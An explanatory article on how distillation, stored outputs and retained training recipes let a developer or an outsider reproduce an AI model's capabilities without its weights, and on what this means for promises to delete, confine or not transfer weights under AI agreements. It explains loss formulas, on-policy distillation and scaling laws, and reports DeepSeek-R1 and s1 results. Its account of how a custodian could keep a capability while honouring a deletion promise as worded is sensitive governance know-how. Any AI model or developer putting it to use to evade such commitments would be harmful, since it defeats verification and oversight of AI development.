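# Distillation and retraining as ways to pass on an AI model's capabilities without its weights

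## What a promise about model weights covers

Distillation and retraining can both give a new AI model the abilities of an older one without copying the older model's weights. In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. In retraining, they repeat the process that produced the original. Both matter for proposed AI agreements in which a developer promises to delete a model, keep it in one place, or keep it out of other hands. Such a promise covers the model's weights, but the people who ask for it usually worry about what the model can do.

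### How the file comes about

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The phrase "persistent homology", from *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026), may become two tokens or several, depending on how the software splits it. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. The model computes these probabilities from the input using numbers called weights, or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes each weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network. Training starts with roughly random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to make the true next token more probable.

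Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal of information but has not been trained for particular tasks. Post-training then refines the base model, for instance with sample answers or with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training needs much less computation than pretraining, but Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent progress to it and to extra computation at the time of use. A party that already owns or has downloaded a decent base model can therefore skip the stage that needs the most computation. Throughout training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, so a single training run leaves many versions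 of the file.

The usual measure of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard estimate

C ≈ 6 × N × T,

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of parameters and T the number of tokens in training. Of the six operations per parameter and token, two go into running the token through the network and four into working out how to change the weights. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, and for these *UberWeb* (2026) counts only the active parameters, those that take part in processing a given token. Its table of published models gives a sense of scale: Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, comes to about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Proposals to restrain AI development often set their limits, or compute thresholds, in the same unit.

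Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that training a frontier model takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, while running it takes a single cluster of a few. Anyone who wants to control a model therefore cares a great deal about its weights, because whoever has them can run the model in a small machine room without repeating the training.

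### Deletion, exclusive custody and non-transfer

A custody commitment is a promise about the weights file, made by the party that holds the weights (the custodian). Its most drastic form is deletion. The custodian must destroy every copy, including checkpoints and backups, because a single surviving copy would let the custodian or someone else run the model again.

Under exclusive custody, the model stays in service but its weights stay in one place so that the model can be overseen. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey ways one state could check that another keeps to an agreement. They consider monitoring every running copy of a model critical to many policy goals but difficult, because the monitors must know of all the copies. One approach they find promising is to use strong security to keep the weights from leaving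 a data centre and then watch that data centre closely.

Some early tools for exclusive custody of weights are appearing. The company OPAQUE has released an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that ties weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than real chips, as Pogorelec (2026) noted in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is setting up new computing systems to better protect its weights against theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Exclusive custody would depend on security measures like this, though this one is not a pledge about where the weights will stay.

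A non-transfer commitment is looser. The custodian may copy the weights and run them anywhere, provided that no other party receives them. This protects a lead, or a boundary between those who have a capability and those who do not. Scher and Thiergart sketch a case in which the United States could govern frontier development by domestic rules alone, at least for a while, if export controls on chips and very strong security around weights preserved its lead. Non-transfer also rules out releasing open weights, which anyone may download and developers cannot recall.

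These purposes can conflict. A company that deletes its model can no longer sell access to it, and one that accepts exclusive custody may have to turn away customers who want to run the model on their own machines. A promise not to transfer the weights might satisfy a government that fears only a foreign rival, but it would not protect one that fears the custodian.

### Why a file differs from a capability

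Model weights are stored in a file with a size, a location and exact contents, so even two parties who distrust each other can agree on a test of whether a given disk holds it. Capabilities have none of these properties. Bengio and colleagues define them as the tasks or functions that a system can perform, and how competently it performs them, in specific conditions. In practice, people measure capability by success on defined tasks, such as the share of a set of programming problems that a model solves.

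A model can become more capable without any change to its weights, for example if it is given more computation at the time of use or software that lets it plan and use tools. Two models with different weights can also have much the same capabilities. If a developer trains the same network twice from different random starting points, almost all the weights will differ, and a number-by-number comparison would not identify either set as a copy of the other, although the two models may score about equally well. A developer that had promised to delete one set could do so, keeping the promise as worded, and continue to use the other.

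The same gap exists in trade secret law. Tiwari (2026) observes in *Learning or Extraction?* that a model's weights may qualify as a trade secret, while its answers are open to customers by design. A competitor can pay for access, respect the rate limits and still copy much of what makes the model valuable without obtaining the weights.

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, a Reuters article published in The Straits Times, reports that distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller systems but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for the article. Bengio and colleagues add that distillation needs an existing teacher model and so cannot directly advance the frontier, though it can speed up the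 spread of advanced capabilities, even from closed models.

A student model with only selected skills could still defeat the purpose of a custody commitment if the concern behind it was one of those skills, such as finding flaws in software. A partial copy matters less if the concern was broad competence across many kinds of work. Whoever drafts a commitment therefore has to decide which capability it is about and what rebuild time would be acceptable. Rebuild time is how long a party needs to regain that capability after the weights are gone.

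### Three routes around the file

A model's capabilities can outlast its weights or spread without them through distillation into a new model, stored outputs, or a retained recipe. Stored outputs are text the model generated that someone keeps as training data. The recipe is everything needed to train a comparable model again.

| Route | What remains | Work still to do | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
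| Distillation | The student's own weights | None, once training is complete | Both; the custodian has much better access |
| Stored outputs | Generated text, with or without soft targets (the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token) | Train a new network on the stock | Both; the outsider has only the answers it received |
| Retained recipe | Code, data, settings, training environments and know-how | Run the training again | The custodian, unless the recipe leaks or its owner publishes it |

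The routes differ mainly in when the developer does the work. A developer that distils its model in advance has a working substitute on the day the original is deleted. With stored outputs, it has a head start but must still find chips and train the substitute. With only a recipe, it must still do almost all the computation, but it need not have prepared anything beyond its ordinary records. A company could also keep all three and use whichever suited it.

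Distilling or retraining a model does not breach a promise that mentions only the original weights. To cover these methods, some drafters add derivation clauses, which extend the promise to derived models (new models trained using another model's outputs or weights).

### What the custodian can do and an outsider cannot

Most of the public argument about distillation concerns outsiders, who can only query a model, and in particular companies that train on the outputs of a rival's model. Custody commitments bind custodians, who are in a far stronger position because they hold the weights.

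The custodian can read every weight and every intermediate value the network computes, and can record the soft targets in full. No terms of service restrict it, and it can switch off the filters that a public product carries. It can query the model as much as its own chips allow. It can also build the new network from parts of the old one instead of training it to imitate the old one. The custodian normally has the training recipe too, because it trained the model.

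The outsider types a prompt and gets text back. It pays for each query, and the provider can refuse, slow down or cut off the account. The outsider can still collect a lot of text. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of drawing billions of tokens from US models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies urge US companies to look for anomalous accounts and, when they suspect distillation, to alter their answers subtly to make those answers less useful for training. No comparable defence exists against a custodian, because the custodian itself would have to apply it.

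The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out months after both were first released, so that entry can only concern later versions. The Straits Times reported that Chinese officials defended distillation to US counterparts as a standard technique. Neither point changes the fact that an outsider can gather training data in bulk from text alone.

Open weights remove the distinction between a model's users and its custodian. In *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, CBS News quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, who compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it. Everyone who downloads the weights has a custodian's access, so a promise by the original developer to delete its own copy achieves very little.

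### If inspectors could prove deletion

Confirming that a custodian has deleted its weights is a separate difficulty. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem because software is easy to copy, the weights of the top open models take up only about 1 TB, and ordinary training already spreads copies across many chips and saves numerous checkpoints. He thinks even tamper-proof logs would not prove deletion, since a developer might extract the weights from its own secure hardware.

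Even if inspectors could prove that every copy of the weights was gone, it would still matter what the developer had left and what it could do with it.

An invented example will help to put numbers on the answer. A developer owns a model whose weights take up 1 TB, with 50 billion active parameters, and has trained it with 10^25 FLOP. It promises to delete the model. By the estimate above, the training covered about 33 trillion tokens:

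10^25 ÷ (6 × 50 billion) ≈ 3.3 × 10^13.

That is close to the 36 trillion tokens in the *UberWeb* table for the Qwen3 models, but the invented run uses about six times as much compute as Qwen3-8B's because the network is larger. At one byte per weight, the file holds about a trillion weights, and a twentieth of them are active for any one token.

Generating a token with this model takes about two operations per active parameter, or 10^11 FLOP. A billion tokens of output would therefore take about 10^20 FLOP, one part in 100,000 of the compute used for the original training. An outsider who collected ten billion tokens of answers would have 0.03 per cent as much text as the model was trained on. That would be a poor start for an outsider with no base model, but one with a good base model needs the answers only for the skills its model lacks.

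If the developer does exactly what it promised, it will delete the 1 TB weights file but will probably still have the training code and data, logs of the model's past outputs, and perhaps a smaller model that it distilled to make the service cheaper to run.

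## Training a new network with full access to the old one

A custodian that still has its model can train a replacement directly from it. The custodian runs the old model (the teacher) and a new network (the student) on the same text, compares the probabilities each assigns to every possible next token, and adjusts the student until its probabilities nearly match the teacher's. An outsider normally receives only the teacher's text output, so they cannot make this comparison in full.

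### The training cycle and its loss

The custodian first decides how many parameters the new network, or student, will have, how to arrange them, and whether to start from random weights or from a base model it already owns. It also needs text to run both networks on, but the text needs no labels or reference answers because the old network, or teacher, supplies the targets.

Training then repeats a short cycle. The custodian feeds a batch of text into both models. At every position, each model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities. A second formula, the loss, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Software calculates how a small change in each of the student's weights would alter the loss, then adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it, leaving the teacher's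 weights unchanged.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual loss. If the teacher's logits are v₁, v₂ and so on, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T).

T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T flattens them, so that unlikely tokens get a larger share. The loss for one position is

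L = λ × T² × H(p, q) + (1 − λ) × H(y, q′), where H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ.

Here p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, q′ is the student's at temperature 1, and y is the true next token in the text. The first part rewards agreement with the teacher, the second rewards predicting the true token, and λ sets the balance between them. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a much lower weight on the second part. The factor T² is included because raising the temperature shrinks the first part's corrections by about that amount.

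Suppose the text so far is "The plumber tightened the pipe with a", and only three words can follow. The teacher's logits for those words are 4, 2 and 0, and the half-trained student's are 3, 0 and 1.

| Next word | Teacher, T = 1 | Student, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrench | 0.867 | 0.844 | 0.665 | 0.629 |
| spanner | 0.117 | 0.042 | 0.245 | 0.140 |
| hammer | 0.016 | 0.114 | 0.090 | 0.231 |

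Both models put "wrench" first, so anyone who saw only their top answers would think the student had nothing left to learn here. The rest of the table shows a mistake: the student rates a hammer above a spanner. At T = 1 and with λ = 1, the loss is

−(0.867 ln 0.844 + 0.117 ln 0.042 + 0.016 ln 0.114) ≈ 0.55.

The lowest possible value is about 0.44, which the student would reach by matching the teacher exactly.

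The correction to each of the student's logits is proportional to p − q, the teacher's probability minus the student's. This difference is +0.023 for "wrench", +0.075 for "spanner" and −0.098 for "hammer". If the update moved the logits by exactly these amounts, the student's new probabilities would be 0.853, 0.045 and 0.102, all slightly closer to the teacher's. Ordinary training on a text that continues with "wrench" would instead lower the probabilities of both other words, even though "spanner" is also a good answer.

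At T = 2, the less likely words count for more, and H(p, q) is about 0.92. With λ = 0.9 and "wrench" as the true next word, the total loss is 0.9 × 4 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.17 ≈ 3.33. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and the custodian can repeat this comparison at billions of positions.

Hinton and colleagues first tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when they trained it in the ordinary way, and 74 when they also trained it to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. They then removed every image of a 3 from the small network's training material. It still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single setting that made it answer "3" too rarely. They chose that correction to suit the test set, so the figure is slightly inflated. The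 small network had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits. A custodian may therefore not need text that covers every skill it wants to keep, though recognising digits is a very simple case.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The gap between the loss in the example (0.55) and its lowest possible value (0.44) is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. It depends on which model comes first. The forward version is

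KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

and the reverse version swaps the two models:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

For the plumber's sentence, forward KL is about 0.11 and reverse KL is about 0.16. "Spanner" contributes most to forward KL because the teacher uses it fairly often and the student hardly does. "Hammer" contributes most to reverse KL because the student uses it far more than the teacher does.

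Minimising forward KL trains the student to assign probability to everything the teacher might plausibly produce. A small student that cannot reproduce the teacher's whole range will spread its probability over all of it, and over some poor continuations that fall between the teacher's likely ones. Minimising reverse KL trains the student to avoid whatever the teacher would rarely produce, so the student may reproduce only one of the teacher's ways of answering and drop the others.

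Developers often save computation by comparing the two models' probabilities for only the most likely tokens. According to Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl*, forward KL then uses the teacher's top tokens and reverse KL uses the student's, so the two can give different results even on the same text.

Forward KL has an advantage over reverse KL at the start of training because it can raise the probability of a token that the student would never have chosen, while reverse KL can only favour or suppress what the student already produces some of the time. For this reason, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) recommends training first on the teacher's examples, which works like forward KL, and then using reverse KL on the student's own answers.

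### On-policy distillation

A student that learns only from existing text or from the teacher's answers never practises recovering from its own mistakes. If it makes a mistake early in a long calculation, it has to continue from text unlike any in its training, and it tends to make more errors. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate the text while the teacher scores it.

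In the version that Thinking Machines Lab describes, the student answers a question and the software records the probability it gave to each token it chose. The teacher then computes its own probability for each of those tokens. The difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities is an estimate of the reverse KL at that point. A token gets a penalty if the student gave it a high probability and the teacher gave it a low one, and the update makes the student less likely to choose it in that place again. The teacher can score a whole finished answer in a single pass, which takes much less compute than generating an answer token by token.

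One of the lab's examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student, a model with 4 billion parameters, treated it as arithmetic and ignored that the ice would melt. The much larger teacher gave high penalties to the tokens where the student's reasoning first went wrong. It gave no penalty to the wrong final answer, which followed from the earlier tokens.

Reinforcement learning, the usual alternative, also lets the student generate the answers, but in its simplest form it gives one mark for the whole answer, so a student whose answer is marked wrong does not learn which step was at fault. On-policy distillation scores every token, which gives the student far more information and can greatly reduce the computation needed. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces a comparison from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open-weight models from Alibaba.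 Both methods started from a model that scored 55.0 per cent on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800, about a tenth of the processor time.

In a more direct test, Thinking Machines Lab trained a base model with 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on mathematics, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in seven to ten times fewer training steps and, by the lab's estimate, with 50 to 100 times less compute. In another run, the student trained on 5,120 of its own answers to a single mathematics question and still came close to the teacher's AIME'24 score.

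These savings do not account for training the teacher. The lab explains that reinforcement learning spends most of its compute searching for good strategies, and a student can copy the final strategy without repeating the search. A custodian already has the result of that search in the old model. It also does not need the graders and practice tasks that guided the original training, because the teacher now provides that guidance. LMSYS (2026), which has built the method into an open training framework, used it to train a student to reason more briefly, as its teacher did, without any task-specific reward. The student kept its performance, and the run used one machine with eight processors.

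Much of the remaining compute goes to generating the student's answers. The 2026 paper *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* reports that each training step took only 20 per cent longer in a variant that runs three fixed models instead of one teacher.

According to the blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026), the paper *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found token-by-token scoring surprisingly brittle on long tasks and proposed a fix. The student also needs to be reasonably capable before this scoring begins. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) first trains its student on 20,000 solutions written by the teacher, using forward KL and ordinary next-token training. The student then answers 50,000 new questions four times each, and the teacher scores the answers with reverse KL. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes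 the same two phases for the smaller models in a family that handles both images and text.

All these students were already base models with broad knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab considers it very difficult to distil what a model learns in pretraining, and the savings it reports apply to later stages of training. A custodian building a new base model needs to know whether a teacher also helps with pretraining.

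### What a teacher saves in pretraining

The most thorough answer so far is in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Apple and the University of Oxford. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. From 697 training runs, they derived a scaling law, a formula that predicts a student's quality before training. They measured quality by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gives to the true next token, so lower values are better.

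Their law for the student's loss is

L_S = L_T + M × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ.

L_T is the teacher's own loss, N the number of parameters in the student, and D the number of tokens it trains on. A, B and the three exponents are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more text, so a very large student with unlimited data ends up with exactly the teacher's loss. M sets how hard this particular teacher is to imitate:

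M = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁).

L₀ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens, and the remaining letters are again fitted constants. M depends on the ratio of L_T to L₀. The teacher's size and the length of its training affect the student only through L_T. The law matched the measured losses to within about 1 per cent, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

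Whether distillation saves anything depends on which costs are counted. At two operations per parameter and token for running a model and six for training it, the bill for one student is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × N_T × D + 6 × N_T × D_T.

The first term covers the student's training, the second covers running the teacher (with N_T parameters) on the student's text, and the third covers the teacher's own training on D_T tokens. Busbridge and colleagues use a slightly more exact count for small models. If all three terms count, ordinary pretraining gives a better model than distillation. They point out that the opposite result would be odd, since it would mean that learning from the data through a second model worked better than learning from it directly.

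If the teacher already exists, the compute for training it no longer counts. Distillation then produces a better student than ordinary pretraining for the same compute, up to a limit that rises with the size of the student. Beyond that limit, the two methods perform equally well if the teacher is ideal for that student, and ordinary pretraining performs better if it is not.

According to the published constants, a student with a billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens would reach a loss of about 2.24 by ordinary pretraining, and about 2.20 with a teacher whose own loss is 2.0. At a trillion tokens, which is more than the researchers used in any run, both methods would give about 2.14, so the teacher would no longer help. A larger student would keep benefiting from a good teacher over more training tokens.

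A custodian about to delete its model is in this favourable position because it has already spent the compute to train the teacher. The only extra compute is the second term, for running the teacher. If the student is as large as the teacher, this adds a third to the student's training compute. If the student is a tenth of the teacher's size, running the teacher takes more than three times as much compute as training the student, but the total is still far below what a full-sized replacement would need. The custodian can avoid some of this compute if it saved the teacher's probabilities during earlier work.

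The custodian does have a deadline, because the teacher must score the text before its weights are deleted. The time between signing a commitment and deleting the weights is therefore important.

The evidence is limited because the largest models in the study are far smaller than today's leading systems, and the web text used to train them is poor preparation for reasoning. Most of the models performed close to chance on tests of mathematics and broad knowledge. Busbridge and colleagues list several model families, including Google's Gemma, whose developers reported that distillation in pretraining improved results, and one study that found the opposite. In their own experiments, a temperature of 1 worked best and forward KL consistently beat reverse KL. This does not conflict with the success of reverse KL in on-policy distillation, because there the student already has broad knowledge and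 generates the text itself.

### The capacity gap

As the teacher improves, the student first improves too, then stops improving, and eventually gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

In the scaling law, the gap comes from the factor M, which grows when the teacher is much stronger than the student could become alone. With a teacher whose loss is 2.0, the student with a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens reaches a loss of about 2.20. With a much better teacher, whose loss is 1.6, it reaches only about 2.24, no better than with no teacher. The second teacher is stronger than any in the study, so this figure is an extrapolation, but Busbridge and colleagues also measured students getting worse once their teachers improved past a certain point. The divergence between student and teacher kept growing as the teachers improved, so the better teachers were harder to imitate.

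One explanation comes from a simplified mathematical model in which a teacher builds its answers from a list of basic patterns and divides a fixed total strength among them. A stronger teacher uses more patterns. Once it uses patterns that a small student can't represent, it gives less weight to the ones the student could have learned, and the student copies the weakened version. A small experiment with simple networks gave the same U-shaped curve both when the researchers enlarged the teacher and when they kept its size and trained it for longer, so size alone is not the cause.

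The capacity gap gives someone relying on a custody commitment some reassurance about small, cheap copies, but much less about a custodian willing to pay for a large student. The student doesn't have to be smaller than the teacher, and in some runs students larger than their teachers outperformed them, though with enough data they drifted back to the teacher's level. A custodian can also narrow the gap in stages. Busbridge and colleagues cite earlier work that passed the teacher's abilities through models of intermediate size, and other work that stopped the teacher's training early. A developer that kept checkpoints from the original run already has weaker versions of its model to use as teachers.

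How much of a large model's ability survives in practice, outside these measures of average loss, is a separate matter.

### Why the two models need share nothing

None of the teacher's weights are copied into the student in this process. The teacher influences the student only through the probabilities it computes, and the student can produce similar probabilities with entirely different weights. Hinton and colleagues suggested that people had been slow to see this because they identified a network's knowledge with its parameter values. Hinton and colleagues proposed treating that knowledge as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs, which need not belong to any particular network. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) likewise describes a network's knowledge as being in its probabilities as well as its weights, and notes that distillation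 can transfer it to a network with a different architecture.

*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) distils Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for any one token, into students with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The students are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so they lack the teacher's mechanism for choosing which parts to run. Their weights files differ from the teacher's in size, layout and content.

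The loss requires both models to give probabilities for the same list of tokens, but models from different developers usually split text differently. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a method that gets around this by comparing models using the bytes that make up their tokens. A custodian designing its own student can avoid the problem by reusing the old model's vocabulary.

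A custodian may still choose to keep part of the old network, for example by removing some layers and using distillation to recover the lost performance. This usually takes less training than starting from random weights, but the new file is then made directly from the old weights, so a commitment that covers modified copies would apply to it. Only a derivation clause would cover a student trained from random weights.

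## Training a new network from the model's text alone

An outsider who can see a teacher model's text but not its probabilities can still train a student model on that text. The outsider sends the teacher questions, collects the answers, discards the poor ones and trains an existing base model on the rest. Researchers have used this method to bring small models close to much larger ones on mathematics and programming. US companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of using it on American models on a very large scale.

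### Questions, answers, filtering and fine-tuning

The outsider starts by choosing questions that call for the skill it wants to copy. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, most of them in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models answer each. They stored each question with the model's written reasoning and solution.

Developers then filter the text. In mathematics and programming, software can check an answer by comparing it with a known solution or running the code. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning model R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The team sampled several answers to each question, kept only the correct ones, and threw out reasoning that switched between languages or was hard to read. Muennighoff and colleagues removed questions that their student, or a smaller model from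 the same family, could already answer.

The outsider then fine-tunes a base model, which means training it further on this much smaller set of text. At each position the loss is

L = −ln q(y),

where y is the token the teacher wrote and q(y) is the probability the student gave it. Pretraining uses the same loss, with web pages and books in place of the teacher's answers.

If the teacher picks its tokens according to its own probabilities, the average of this loss over many answers is

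Σᵢ pᵢ × (−ln qᵢ) = H(p, q),

which is the soft-target loss at a temperature of 1. Text alone therefore pushes the student towards the same probabilities, only less efficiently. In the plumber's sentence, a custodian can read off in a single pass that the teacher gives "wrench" a probability of 0.867 and "spanner" 0.117. An outsider who asks once will probably see only "wrench", and would have to ask eight or nine times on average before "spanner" turned up.

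### Why written reasoning teaches more than answers

A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. When it writes out its working, it spreads the work on a hard problem over many tokens, and each step can build on earlier ones.

Suppose a wholesaler sells 38 boxes of 24 pens and takes back 57 faulty pens. If the outsider collects only the answer, 855, the student has to learn to get from the question to the answer in one step. The teacher's working might be 40 × 24 = 960, then 960 − 2 × 24 = 912, then 912 − 57 = 855. A student trained on this working can easily predict each step from the one before, and can use the same method (round up, then correct) on other numbers.

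Reasoning also provides far more training material per question. An answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, which carries at most ten bits of information. The average mathematics sample in DeepSeek's training set has 6,094 tokens, and the student gets a correction at each one.

Reasoning that leads to a wrong answer can still be useful for training. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a student model on 1,000 samples, though their automated grader marked only 53.6 per cent of the answers correct. They kept the others because they wanted the student to learn the way of reasoning, and it improved a great deal.

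The method depends heavily on the base model, partly because the training set is so much smaller than the pretraining data. DeepSeek's training set, one of the larger ones that a developer has publicly described, contains about 4.3 billion tokens (804,745 samples with an average length of 5,355 tokens). The Qwen3 models were pretrained on more than 8,000 times as much text. A student can learn how to approach a problem from a few billion tokens, but it must already have learned most of the mathematics, programming languages and facts.

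### The DeepSeek-R1 experiment

DeepSeek had R1's weights, but it trained the student models only on text R1 had generated, so an outsider with the same text could have done the same. About half of the samples were mathematics and a quarter were code. The company fine-tuned six models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, going through the data two or three times, and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. Separately, it trained one of the same starting models, Qwen2.5-32B, by reinforcement learning without a teacher.

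The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. For comparison, the table includes GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024 that does not write out long reasoning before answering.

| Model | AIME'24 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
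| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
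| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored within about seven points of R1 on AIME'24 with a twentieth as many parameters. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the two models do a similar amount of computation per token, and the student mainly saves memory.

The comparison with R1 slightly understates how well the copying worked. About 600,000 of the samples came from a checkpoint that DeepSeek saved after the first round of reinforcement learning, and about 200,000 from the data pipeline of V3, an earlier model. The checkpoint scored 74.0 per cent on AIME'24 and 63.5 on LiveCodeBench. The 32-billion-parameter student almost equalled the checkpoint that generated its reasoning samples on AIME'24, though it had the advantage of being trained on only the checkpoint's correct answers.

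Reinforcement learning alone did much worse. The 32-billion-parameter model trained this way on over five million of its own answers, in more than 10,000 steps, scored about 26 points lower on AIME'24 and 17 lower on LiveCodeBench than the model trained on 800,000 samples. Guo and colleagues conclude that distillation works better for small models and takes less computing power, though they think that moving beyond the best existing models may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

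The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved three times as many AIME'24 problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The science questions demand a lot of factual knowledge, which text can't easily supply to a network with so little room to store it. The base model also matters. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, which started from a model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, beat the slightly larger Llama student on both mathematics tests but lost to it on programming.

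By the usual estimate, three passes through the data cost the 32-billion student

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (3 × 4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP,

about one part in 700 of the compute that went into pretraining Qwen3-8B, a much smaller network. This leaves out the pretraining of the student's own base model, which Alibaba had already paid for and given away.

DeepSeek tested its students only on reasoning, so the table doesn't cover writing, long documents or large software projects. The AIME'24 problems were also public before Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models, so some of them may have been in a base model's pretraining data. That could inflate the absolute scores, but it can't easily explain the gap between distillation and reinforcement learning, because both models started from the same base model.

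### How little text can be enough

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to know how small the training set could be. They picked 1,000 difficult questions across 50 fields from their large pool and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a version of the same Qwen model that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions, on Gemini's answers to them. This took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's scores rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent on AIME'24, from 84.0 to 92.6 per cent on MATH-500, and from 49.0 to 56.6 per cent on GPQA Diamond.

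The headline AIME'24 score is 56.7 per cent rather than 50.0 because, when the model was about to stop reasoning, the software added the word "Wait" and made it continue. This gained two more of the test's 30 problems. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that longer reasoning appears to help such models largely because the shorter answers in the comparison were cut off. The 50.0 per cent score is the better measure of what the student learned from the text.

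Training on all 59,000 questions brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000, while choosing 1,000 at random, or only by length or variety, lowered the AIME'24 score by around 30 per cent on average. Since the other 58,000 examples added so little, the model probably didn't learn much new mathematics from the chosen 1,000. More likely, it learned to make fuller use of what it already knew from pretraining. Guo and colleagues similarly think that reinforcement learning draws out a potential for reasoning that base models already have.

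Muennighoff and colleagues also list AIME'24 scores for other students with 32 billion parameters, trained on different amounts of text from different teachers.

| Student | Training samples | Teacher | Student's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, without the added "Wait" | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | R1 | 63.3 | 79.8 |
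| DeepSeek's Qwen student | 800,000 | R1 and its checkpoint | 72.6 | 79.8 |

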